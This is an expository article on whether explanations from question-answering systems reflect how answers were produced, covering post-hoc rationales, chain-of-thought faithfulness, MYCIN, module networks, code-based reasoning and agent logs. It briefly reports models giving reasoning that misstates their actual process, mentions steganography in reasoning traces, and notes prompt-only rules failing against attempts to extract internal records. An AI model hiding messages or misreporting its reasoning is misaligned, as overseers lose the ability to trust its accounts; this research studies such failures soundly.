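# Recorded Decisions and After-the-Fact Rationales as Explanations in Question Answering

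## What it means to explain an answer

In question answering, a computer system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. The system may work from a passage that comes with the question, from a database or a picture, or only from what it learned in training. Many systems also return an explanation, which *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as an account of why and how the model produced a particular output. By this definition, a sound argument that the answer is correct can still be a poor explanation, because it may not describe how the system arrived at the answer.

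A passenger wants to know whether they can reach a museum before it closes at 15:30. Their flight lands at 14:10, the next bus leaves 50 minutes later, and the ride takes 40 minutes. One system might work out the answer in three steps and store the result of each.

| Step | Works from | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the departure | landing at 14:10, wait of 50 minutes | 15:00 |
| Find the arrival | 15:00, ride of 40 minutes | 15:40 |
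| Compare with closing time | 15:40 and 15:30 | no |

The table is a decision-sequence explanation, a record of the intermediate choices or results that a system produced on its way to an answer, offered to explain that answer. Another system might print "no" straight away and then add a sentence explaining it.

> The next bus leaves at 15:00 and takes 40 minutes, so the passenger would reach the museum ten minutes after it closes.

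That sentence is a post-hoc rationale, a justification that a system produces after it has fixed the answer. Everything in it is true, and most readers would probably prefer it to the table. But the system could have produced the same sentence after reaching "no" in a different way, for instance because most questions ending in "in time?" in its training data had that answer. An intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether the answer changes, distinguishes the two systems. If someone overwrites 15:40 with 15:20 before the comparison step runs, the step-by-step system answers "yes". Editing the sentence doesn't change the other system's answer, because that system fixed its answer before it wrote the sentence.

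Readers often cannot tell from a language model's text alone which kind of explanation they have. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) prints a typical prompt for a post-hoc rationale, which calls for a short answer copied from the passage, followed by one to three sentences on "why the answer follows from the context". A model can fully meet this request by making an argument about the passage, without reporting anything about itself.

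Models also write reasoning before they answer, in free text known as a chain of thought. (The broader term "trace" covers any written record of steps that accompanies an answer.) Even when the reasoning comes first, it may not be how the model reached the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that the model has settled on before it writes the chain. In that case, the reasoning is a post-hoc rationale even though it appears before the answer.

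Explanations also differ in where they come from. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes introspective explanations, which draw on the system's own decision process, from post-hoc rationalisations, which come from another module or from an observer with no inside information. The paper compares a rationalisation to a curve fitted to data points, because it can match the system on every case tried so far and be wrong on the next. In general, only further testing will show where it is wrong. A language model that explains its own answer does not fit neatly into either category, because the same network writes both the answer and the explanation, but nothing ensures that the explanation draws on the computation behind the answer.

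### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the two terms that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. A printout of every number inside a neural network would be faithful but not plausible, and the museum sentence is plausible whether or not it is faithful. To show the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

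Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Users performing better with explanations isn't evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

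They also don't require the answer to be correct, since an explanation method should work on a system's mistakes too. If the three-step system adds incorrectly, records an arrival at 15:50, and answers "no" on that basis, its record is still faithful because it shows the faulty arithmetic that led to the answer.

Barez and colleagues give a more recent and more detailed definition. For them an explanation is faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, which is to say a simplified model that keeps the causally important parts and the relations between them. It need not mention every internal operation. They break this down into four conditions:

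- Causal relevance: each step matters to the conclusion. If a step can turn into its own negation and the answer stays put, the step was idle.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from some other source, such as a hint in the prompt that the model copied without saying so.
- Completeness: the explanation discloses all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the relevant standards of correctness, such as logic or law.

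The paper is inconsistent about soundness. It says that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly, but later calls the four conditions jointly necessary. The 15:50 record is a reason to prefer the more lenient reading. Soundness matters a lot to anyone who wants to rely on the system, but requiring it for faithfulness would make every accurate report of a mistake unfaithful.

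Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information, which means it will fail to match that process on some input. In 2020 much of the literature consisted of finding such inputs and declaring methods unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to go on indefinitely with little benefit to anyone. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want a way to say that a method is faithful enough for a given use. The degree of faithfulness might vary by model and task, so that a method works for the sentiment of film reviews but fails for question answering. It might also vary between regions of the input, down to single questions. They left how to measure it as an open problem.

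The same paper warns builders of step-by-step systems that calling a design "inherently interpretable" is a claim researchers should test with the same methods they apply to rationales. If the comparison step in the museum example also has access to the original question, it could produce an answer without using the recorded 15:40, even though the table looks transparent.

### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

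*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness from causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the decision process, which in practice means that it names what influenced the answer. A trace has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it, so that changing the trace can change the answer. Only causal faithfulness restricts the design of the system, which must at least produce the trace before the answer. If the system that printed "no" did rely on the 15:00 departure and the 40-minute ride, its sentence names the true influences even though the sentence played no part in producing the answer.

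Siegel and colleagues present causal faithfulness as an added criterion, but in their appendix they argue for measuring the two separately. One reason is that as models improve, they can solve more problems without writing anything down. A model that can do the bus sum this way may still write out accurate steps that its answer does not depend on. The other reason is that an answer can depend on a trace that is uninformative. Suppose a model writes "the ride is pleasant" when the passenger will be late and "the ride is smooth" when the passenger will be early, then bases its answer on the adjective. Swapping the adjective flips the answer, so the trace is causally faithful, but a reader learns nothing about the buses from it. Siegel and colleagues say this could happen if the model's use of words drifted away from ordinary usage, or if training pressure led to steganography, the hiding of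 messages in innocent-looking text.

Within the causal kind, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes sufficiency from necessity. A chain of thought is sufficient if it determines the answer, and necessary if the model actually uses it. The museum sentence looks sufficient because anyone who reads it will conclude "no". A rationale can be sufficient and match the answer every time even if the model answers directly from the prompt.

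*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point in symbols. Let $e_1$ be the question, $e_2$ the intermediate result, and $e_3$ the answer. Correct reasoning applies a function $f_1$ to get from $e_1$ to $e_2$, then a function $f_2$ to get from $e_2$ to $e_3$, and $f$ stands for the two together. The model sees both the question and the intermediate result when it writes the answer, so its last step is some function $\hat f_2(e_1, e_2)$. The paper distinguishes two pure cases:

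$$\text{stepwise: } \hat f_2(e_1,e_2) = f_2(e_2) \qquad\qquad \text{skip-step: } \hat f_2(e_1,e_2) = f(e_1)$$

When the intermediate result is right for the question, the two expressions are equal, so no number of correct and consistent chains can show which kind of model wrote them. The models can be told apart only by pairing a question with an intermediate result that is wrong for it. For example, given the original question and a recorded arrival of 15:20, a stepwise model answers "yes" and a skip-step model answers "no". The paper calls a model "perfectly faithful" only if it is stepwise and also gets the first step right. This standard is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's, under which a faithful record can include a wrong first step.

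### Four causal structures

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, use causal diagrams to describe the possible relations between trace and answer. They build on the work of Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, where the basic diagram has three variables: the instruction, the chain of thought and the answer. In the earlier paper's example, the instruction is to act as a maths teacher and add 625126 and 542611, the chain of thought is the column-by-column addition, and the answer is 1167737. The experiments keep the question the same and vary the material around it, such as the task description, the wording or a stray remark about what the answer might be.

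In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning alone determines the answer. In a common cause structure, the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but neither of those affects the other. Bao and colleagues say that a model in this condition is explaining rather than reasoning, because it writes its reasoning to suit an answer it already has. In full connection, the instruction affects the reasoning, and both affect the answer. In isolation, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer. The answer comes directly from the question, much as if the model had memorised it, or, as the earlier paper allows, it is random.

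The researchers test which structure a model follows on a task by changing one variable while holding the other fixed and seeing whether accuracy changes.

| Structure | New reasoning, same instruction | New instruction, same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | answer changes | answer stays |
| Common cause | answer stays | answer changes |
| Full connection | answer changes | answer changes |
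| Isolation | answer stays | answer stays |

The quantity they compute for the effect of the reasoning is the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE} = E(Y \mid Z, do(X)) - E(Y \mid Z),$$

where $Z$ is the instruction, $X$ the reasoning and $Y$ the answer, and $do(X)$ means that the experimenter sets the reasoning by hand instead of letting the model write it. An arrow goes into the diagram if the effect passes a test of statistical significance. The labels are therefore less clean than the diagrams. Fu and colleagues say themselves that a real model is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining, and that significance picks out the likeliest structure for a given task. (By this test, models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers form causal chains more often than ordinary chat models do.)

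A decision sequence fits the causal chain, at least when it is built correctly. In the museum table, the comparison step should receive only 15:40 and 15:30. A design like this has a bottleneck, meaning that information from the question can reach the answer only through the recorded steps. This is a stronger property than the chain in Fu and colleagues' experiments. They never vary the question, so they can still classify a model as a chain if it consults its reasoning and also rereads the question.

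*CASE* (2026), which proposes a training method for more faithful reasoning, starts from a similar definition, in which the instruction may influence the answer only through the written chain. Ideally the model would generate its answer from that text alone, but the paper finds this difficult to arrange in natural-language reasoning. Its answer step instead uses the model's internal states at the positions of the written reasoning, which the model computed with access to the instruction. *CASE* counts any information these states retain about the instruction as having passed through the reasoning, although a person reading the text cannot see it.

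A post-hoc rationale fits the common cause structure. The prompt leads to both the answer and the rationale, which agree because they share this origin. When the rationale comes after the answer, the answer also influences the rationale. The four diagrams leave out this arrow because they always place the reasoning first. The rationale does not influence the answer in either case.

An ordinary language model starts from full connection because it is autoregressive, meaning that it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and each token can depend on every token before it. The instruction, the question and the chain of thought all come before the answer, so the answer can depend on any of them. The architecture doesn't require any of the arrows it permits, so a model could behave like any of the four structures on a particular task. Pretraining rewards predicting the next token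 well, and Bao and colleagues suspect that it often teaches a model to imitate the surface of step-by-step reasoning without the causal structure underneath. The presence of a chain of thought therefore doesn't show which structure a model follows, and researchers have to measure this for each model and task.

### MYCIN

Systems that explain themselves using their own records are much older than language models. Stanford researchers built one such system, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules from medical experts. Under one rule, in its English version, an organism is *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.8 if it is spherical and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain).

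The explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the project's members, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group realised that an English translation would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis then expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

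*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with MYCIN in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program answers that this will help determine the category of the organism, lists three facts it has already established, and prints rule 37, which requires the missing fact. When the physician types WHY again, the program moves up one level and explains that the category helps determine the organism's identity under rule 3. The physician can use HOW to move down to the source of a fact. For one of the three facts, the program cites rule 27, and for the gram stain it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. The program produces these explanations from a history tree, which records every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, with the reason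 for each failure.

The printed rule is a translation of the rule that the program ran, so editing the rule changes both the conclusion and the printout. By the definitions above, this is a decision-sequence explanation with a strong claim to both kinds of faithfulness. MYCIN could translate its rules automatically, but it could not read the code of the interpreter that chose and applied them. The programmers wrote their own understanding of the interpreter into the explanation routines, so an account of why the program had not tried some rule was only as accurate as that understanding.

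William Clancey saw what such a printout leaves out when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The central example in his *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but neither fact appears in the program. When asked to justify its advice, MYCIN could only print the rule again. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls an essay he wrote in April 1975, soon after he joined the project, about why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

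The printout also did not explain the order of rules or conditions. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543. The order of conditions within a rule, however, often reflected medical reasoning. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before checking for alcoholism, because a child is unlikely to be an alcoholic, but its author did not record that reason in the rule.

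The order of the rules affected what MYCIN did, so an explanation that omits it is an incomplete account of the process. The effect of tetracycline on teeth played no part in any computation, so omitting it doesn't make the explanation less faithful. Including it would make the explanation more satisfying, but no longer purely a report of what the program did. Clancey wrote a demonstration program that included similar background in its explanations of the meningitis rules. Its explanation of a rule about alcoholism was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs. This is a good rationale for MYCIN's answer, and a student needs to know it, but it is post-hoc because MYCIN had never used it.

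An explanation can be useful even if it is false. Medical students learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose, and Clancey reports that the picture still worked as a memory aid after research had discredited it.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five overlapping reasons for wanting a program to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Debugging requires a faithful explanation, since there is no point in repairing a step the program never took. A plausible explanation is enough for persuasion. The project also had a strong interest in acceptance. A survey of 200 physicians later found that good explanations were their most important requirement for a consultation program.

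Clancey first thought of the missing justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he preferred to call them design rationales, meaning reasons for modelling the medicine one way rather than another, and he thought any number of them could be given for or against a rule as circumstances changed. The museum table lacks such justifications too. It records that the system used a 50-minute wait, but not why the timetable is right or why nobody considered a taxi.

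## Systems that record a program or a series of actions

MYCIN's programmers wrote its rules by hand, and the program ran exactly the rules it printed. Most later question-answering systems learn at least some of their steps from data, which makes a faithful record harder to get. One approach is to have the system write a program for each question and run it. Another is to have ordinary software log a language model's searches and tool calls. Both approaches usually guarantee a faithful record of only part of the process that leads from question to answer.

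### Neural module networks

Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks in 2016. A module is a component with one named job, such as finding, filtering or counting. A parser turns the question into a program of module calls, and an executor runs the program on a picture or a passage. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) describes one version for pictures and one for text.

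The picture version decides whether a sentence correctly describes what it is shown. Its program for "All the dogs are black" is:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

Before the program runs, an object detector draws boxes around the things in the picture. The executor then runs the modules in order, starting with the innermost. The `find` module takes the word "dogs" and gives every box a probability, which should be high for dogs and low for everything else. These probabilities form a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The `filter` module takes this vector and the word "black" and returns a new vector, in which only black dogs should keep a high probability. Then `count` turns each vector into a number, and `equal` compares the two numbers.

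Suppose the picture contains a black dog and a brown dog, and the detector has drawn four boxes. The table gives invented probabilities for a run in which the modules work as intended and for a faulty run.

| Box | `find[dogs]`, intended | `filter[black]`, intended | `find[dogs]`, faulty | `filter[black]`, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Brown dog | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
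| Red cushion | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Wooden chair | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.99 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 1.01 |

The simplest `count` module adds up the probabilities. In both runs the totals round to 2 and 1, so the system correctly answers "false". In the faulty run, `find` missed the brown dog, but the total is still right because `find` gave some probability to a cushion and a chair. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so it would not penalise this error. When Subramanian and colleagues compared module outputs with human annotations, they found that training on final answers alone did not make modules do what their names describe.

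With this `count` module, the answer depends only on the two recorded vectors, and anyone can work out how editing a probability would change the answer. That part of the record is causally faithful by design, but the design doesn't guarantee that a module called `find[dogs]` finds dogs.

A more powerful `count` can remove even the dependence on the vectors. Subramanian and colleagues discuss using a small neural network that also receives the visual features of the boxes. This network can learn to do the finding and filtering itself, and then the printed probabilities no longer determine the count. Simply adding the probabilities avoids this problem, but it counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. They also describe a compromise with fewer than 300 learned parameters, which ignores overlapping and low-confidence boxes without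 using the visual features.

Information can also bypass the program before the first module runs. In the picture version, a neural network encodes the sentence and the boxes together, so the representation of "dogs" that `find` receives may already carry information about "black". `find` could then return only black dogs, and `filter` would have nothing to remove. This is less likely if the modules receive representations of words that don't depend on the rest of the sentence.

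The choice of program needs to be examined separately. For pictures, Subramanian and colleagues supplied correct programs instead of using a parser. Their text version uses a learned parser and records the program it chooses, but not why it chose that program. They also study an `extract-answer` module that takes the answer directly from the passage. A program consisting of this one call is valid, but it doesn't show how the system found the answer. Leaving out a module causes a different problem. Without a module that picks the largest number, a question about the longest touchdown becomes `find[touchdown]`, and `find` has to determine which touchdown was longest.

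### Counting objects one at a time

In a module network a cushion can count as 0.36 of a dog, which makes mistakes hard to see. Trott, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Interpretable Counting for Visual Question Answering*, built a model that has to make whole choices. An object detector again proposes boxes, and the model scores each one for how well it fits the question. It then picks the box with the highest score, adds it to the count and adjusts the scores of the others. It repeats this until no remaining box scores higher than a learned stopping value:

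$$a^t = \operatorname{argmax}\,[\kappa^t, \zeta], \qquad \kappa^{t+1} = \kappa^t + \rho(a^t, \cdot)$$

Here $\kappa^t$ is the list of scores at step $t$, $\zeta$ is the stopping value, $a^t$ is the choice, and $\rho(a^t,\cdot)$ is the set of adjustments that follow from it. The adjustments depend on the question and on the boxes' similarity and overlap.

For example, suppose the question is "How many dogs are there?" and the detector has drawn two boxes around the same black dog, with scores of 2.0 and 1.8, and one around a brown dog, with a score of 1.5. The stopping value is 1.0. The model first picks the box that scored 2.0. Because the second box covers the same dog, the adjustment lowers its score from 1.8 to, say, −1.2. The model then picks the brown dog's box. No remaining box scores above 1.0, so the model stops and answers "2".

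The answer is the number of boxes chosen, so the record always matches the answer. This design did not reduce the model's accuracy. On 5,000 test questions, it scored 57.7%, while a leading system of the time, which classified the answer from a weighted average of image features, scored 52.7%. A version that added up fractions of objects scored 50.2%.

Trott and colleagues trained the model only on final counts, not on which objects to choose. In one of their examples, a "correct failure", the model returns the right number, 3, after counting three objects unrelated to the question. In another, it counts a sleeve as a tie. The boxes make both mistakes obvious. The record is faithful in each case by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, since these are the objects the model counted. But a neural network produces the scores, and the record doesn't explain why a sleeve got a high one. The guarantee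 covers only the step from the chosen boxes to the number.

### Answering from written clues

A list of boxes is less useful for a question such as whether a plane is landing or taking off. For questions like this, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Clue Bottlenecks*, put sentences between the image and the answer. Their system has two parts, which they write as

$$y = f(g(x)),$$

where $x$ is the image and question and $y$ is the answer. The first part, $g$, writes short statements about the image called visual clues, for instance that the nose of the plane points up and that the plane is moving away from the ground. The second part, $f$, never sees the image. For each candidate answer it takes a statement such as "The plane is taking off" and rates from 1 to 9 how likely that is, given the clues. The candidate with the highest rating becomes the answer.

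Fu, Zhou and colleagues compared the clue-based system with an ordinary model built from the same pretrained system, BLIP-2. The clue-based system scored 74.8% against the ordinary model's 71.5% on their own test set of reasoning questions, 57.8% against 58.1% on the benchmark VQA-v2, and 40% against 42% on another benchmark, GQA. Each test used about 300 questions, so these gaps are weak evidence about which system is more accurate. The results do suggest that using written clues doesn't greatly reduce accuracy.

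The bottleneck is real, since $f$ can't use the image to correct or ignore a clue. But it is incomplete, because the candidate answers come from the ordinary model, which does have access to the image. If that model has already narrowed the options to the right answer and an absurd one, the clues contribute little to the choice.

The clues can also be uninformative. Fu, Zhou and colleagues note that $g$ sometimes writes the answer into them. For the question "Is one of people a musician?", one clue is "There is a musician in the picture". This clue is causally faithful because the answer depends on it, but the reader learns nothing about how the system recognised a musician.

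Fu, Zhou and colleagues say that $f$ must be easy for a person to understand, but their $f$ is a language model with 70 billion parameters. It reads all the clues together and returns a rating, without showing which clue mattered or how far it relied on general knowledge instead. The guarantee therefore rules out direct use of the image at the last step, but doesn't cover how $g$ chose the clues or how $f$ weighed them.

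### Translating the question into code

The last step is much easier to understand if a conventional program carries it out. In *Faithful CoT*, the method that Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) present in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a language model translates the question into symbolic code, and a deterministic solver runs the code to get the answer. A deterministic solver always returns the same result for the same input. For the passenger who wants to reach the museum by 15:30, the translation might be a few lines of Python, with times in minutes after midnight:

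```
landing   = 14*60 + 10        # the flight lands at 14:10
departure = landing + 50      # the next bus leaves 50 minutes later
arrival   = departure + 40    # the ride takes 40 minutes
closing   = 15*60 + 30        # the museum closes at 15:30
answer    = arrival <= closing
```

The solver finds that 940 is greater than 930 and returns "false", so the answer is "no". It receives only the code and has no access to the question or to similar ones, so the answer depends only on the code. This guarantee doesn't cover the comments, because the solver skips them. For example, a comment could give the ride time as 40 minutes next to a line that adds 20.

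Lyu and colleagues tested the method on ten benchmarks, and it beat ordinary chain of thought on nine. The relative gains in accuracy were 6.3% on mathematical word problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that combine several facts and 21.4% on working out relations between people. Part of the advantage probably comes from the solver, which doesn't make mistakes in arithmetic or logic. Such mistakes were a more serious weakness in the language models of 2023 than in current ones.

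The main objection is that the translation into code is itself unexplained. Deciding which facts matter and how they fit together is often the hard part of a question, and the language model does this opaquely. In the extreme case, the model could infer "no" from the type of question and write `answer = False`, which the solver would run faithfully. It could also write five sensible-looking lines because they lead to an answer it had already reached. The guarantee covers only what happens after the code is written, so it can't rule out either possibility. Because the code is precise, readers can check it against the question and find a wrong number or a missing condition, but they can't learn from it why the model wrote the correct parts.

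*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses the same division of labour for logic problems, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The answer's correctness depends on that condition, but the record is faithful either way, because code that misstates the problem still shows how the solver got its result, as with the mistaken 15:50 in the museum table. A final stage in *Logic-LM* puts the solver's result back into ordinary language. When a language model does this, the guarantee of faithfulness doesn't cover the sentence the user reads.

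A more recent design, *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), also acknowledges that translation errors remain. A language model turns the problem into a set of logical constraints, $\Phi$, and a solver checks whether $\Phi$ is consistent with a yes-or-no question $q$ and with its negation. If $\Phi$ is consistent with only one of them, that one gives the answer. If it is consistent with both, the constraints don't settle the question, and if it is consistent with neither, they contradict each other. The system then relaxes the constraints and uses the language model again to look for where the chain of reasoning breaks, so the answer no longer depends on the solver alone.

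Experiments support moving the last step out of the language model. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) compares models that read an intermediate structure in their own context with models that pass it to an external tool. Across eight models and four datasets, the tool almost eliminated the gap between what the structure implied and what the models answered. The larger Qwen models had been among the least faithful when predicting the output of code. They seemed to work out the output from the source code and ignore the recorded trace. The tool improved these models the most.

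### Logs of searches and tool calls

Solvers need all the relevant facts in the code, but many questions require facts that the system has to look up. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching, and use the results. The familiar log of thoughts, actions and observations comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Its agent answered questions using Wikipedia and had three actions: `search` returned the start of an article, `lookup` found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish` returned the answer. Before each action, the model wrote a thought, such as what it needed to find next. A thought's only effect is to become part of the text that the model reads when it continues.

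With PaLM-540B, a large Google model, ReAct answered 27.4% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles, while ordinary chain of thought answered 29.4%. On Fever, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain of thought scored 56.3%. Yao and colleagues also read a sample of HotpotQA runs. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. ReAct failed through poor reasoning, including repeating the same step, more often than chain of thought did, and 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

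Yao and colleagues say that people can inspect the reasoning traces to understand the basis of the model's actions, but the log supports this only in part. The recorded searches and results establish what the agent did and what it received, because software outside the model ran the searches and returned the text. The thoughts are ordinary chain of thought, so they may not have determined the actions. Removing them lowered the scores by only about two percentage points, to 25.7% on HotpotQA and 58.9% on Fever.

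Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether the content of the thoughts matters, using a text-based household game. They replaced the thoughts in the ReAct prompt's worked examples with a stock phrase that had no information about the task. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, and two versions of GPT-3.5 changed by less than four points. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little. However, Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every model they tried. They also changed the thoughts in the examples and not those the agents wrote during a run, so the results can't show whether a particular logged thought influenced the next action.

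An action that took place may have had no influence on the answer. *ToolGate* (2026) examines agents that answer questions about images, comparing the answer an agent would give immediately before a tool call with the one it would give immediately after. Most calls left the answer unchanged, though some of these may still have helped with a later step. Other calls changed a right answer to a wrong one, which happened in 43 of the 309 cases where the agent's answer was right and the tool's output was wrong. Both kinds of call leave the same kind of entry in a log.

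*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for agents, lists what a record of a tool call should contain: the tool, the arguments passed to it, its output, and how the output affected later reasoning or actions. Ordinary software can record the first three during the call. The fourth is a causal claim, and establishing it requires an intervention, such as rerunning the agent with a different tool output.

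The same difficulty arises with sources. A log can prove that a passage was in the model's input when it wrote the answer, but a citation also suggests that the model used the passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) separates correct citations, where the document supports the statement, from faithful ones, where the system relied on the document. In its experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control to an existing method and found a much lower rate, roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from. An unfaithful citation is a post-hoc rationale, even if the log shows that the model received the passage well before it answered.

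### Records enforced by software

An agent that writes its own log could leave things out. Two designs from 2026 address this by having ordinary software control what is recorded and what can happen without a record.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording the reasoning behind an agent's commitments. Its fields include the claim, the kind of reasoning it requires, the evidence, the objections, any missing information and a verdict. The system may not make a lasting change, such as storing a memory or approving a plan, without a valid record that includes a verdict. Software checks the form of each record before storing it, and nobody can alter the record afterwards. Corrections go into a new version linked to the old one.

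Their example is an invented flood rescue. A forecasting model predicts that sending a boat through a northern channel will succeed, with a score of 0.92. The record also shows that the forecast has weak support and that conditions are unlike those the model covers, so a check fails and the boat is held. The record lists the missing observation. A drone then finds debris in the channel, a new version of the record marks the route as rejected, and the boat heads south. An investigator could later see which forecast was on file, why the system held the boat back and what changed.

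The guarantee covers the record's existence, form and history, but not the truth of its contents. Chang and Chang state that "gates verify field consistency, not field truth", and a writer that invents evidence could pass every check. They also allow one call to a language model to write an entire record, which could then be a post-hoc rationale in an orderly format. They propose testing whether a fresh judge can reach the same verdict from the record alone and whether removing the decisive evidence changes the verdict. Success on the first test would show that the record is sufficient for the verdict, and success on the second would help show that the evidence made a difference. Chang and Chang have not yet run either test.

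Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, built a working system that answers investors' questions about 25 Korean companies. Program code determines which statements the system may present as facts. For example, a statement of Samsung Electronics' 2024 revenue becomes available only after the code has linked it to a registered document and a company. For each question, the code identifies the company, collects sources, selects a few approved statements and plans the answer, recording the result of each stage. Either a fixed template or a language model then produces the answer. The code checks the text, and if the model's version is invalid, the system uses the template instead.

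Ahn and Kim ran 30 fixed questions three times with each of three language models from 2025. The checks that the code enforces, including those for a complete trace and working source links, passed in all 270 runs. But in 72 runs, the part that the model wrote failed at least one check, for instance because it lacked the required structure or references to the selected statements. The system caught and recorded these failures.

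Ahn and Kim also tested whether instructions could replace the code. In 30 of 120 runs with one model, they tried to make it recommend a share or reveal internal records. When the rules were in the prompt but no code enforced them, all 30 attempts succeeded, while the full system blocked every one. A separate filter blocked them too, but it rejected 32 runs, including four harmless ones. These results are good evidence that the software can enforce rules about what reaches the reader. They don't show that it selects the right statements, because the test fixed the selection for each question in advance, and Ahn and Kim did not assess whether the approved statements were correct.

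The log explains more of the answer when the template writes it, because the template fills its sections from the selected statements without using a language model. The log then covers nearly every step from those statements to the text. When a language model writes the answer, the log shows which statements the model received and whether the answer refers to them. But the model may have based its interpretation on something it learned in training, and the log would look the same.

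## Language models confined to recorded steps

A stricter design than a log splits the work into small calls to a language model and restricts the text each call receives, which limits the information it can use. Some researchers have built pipelines of such calls, and others have trained a single model whose answer has to depend on its written reasoning.

### Selection and inference

In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) found that the language models of the time handled single steps of logic fairly well but struggled to chain them together. Their method divides each step into two calls to the model. The selection call receives the question and a set of statements, called the context, and picks a few of them. The inference call receives only these and writes a new statement that follows from them. The program adds the new statement to the context and begins the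 next step.

When the model could write its selections freely, it often made up facts. Creswell and colleagues therefore had the model score every statement in the context, and the program selected the most likely one. With five worked examples in the prompt and no further training, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.75% on ten logic tasks. The same model scored 41.32% with ordinary chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. The method ran for a fixed number of steps and returned the last inference, even if it did not answer the question.

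Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, developed this into a fuller question-answering system. They added a "halter", which decides when to stop and gives the answer, and a value function, which rates unfinished traces. Each part is a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained separately on worked proofs. In one example, the system has to choose the best of four ways to reduce air traffic congestion at an airport.

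| Step | Selected statements | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runways are pathways for planes; airports have runways | An airport runway is a pathway for planes |
| 2 | The inference from step 1; more pathways usually mean less congestion | More runways at an airport usually mean less congestion |

The halter matches the last inference to the option of adding runways.

The selection model writes labels such as "sent 3", and ordinary code replaces each label with the statement it stands for. A label can point only to a statement in the context or to an earlier inference, so the model has no way to add a fact of its own. With $q$ for the question and $C_k$ for the context at step $k$, the two calls and the update are:

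$$s_k = \text{Select}(q, C_k), \qquad i_k = \text{Infer}(s_k), \qquad C_{k+1} = C_k \cup \{i_k\}$$

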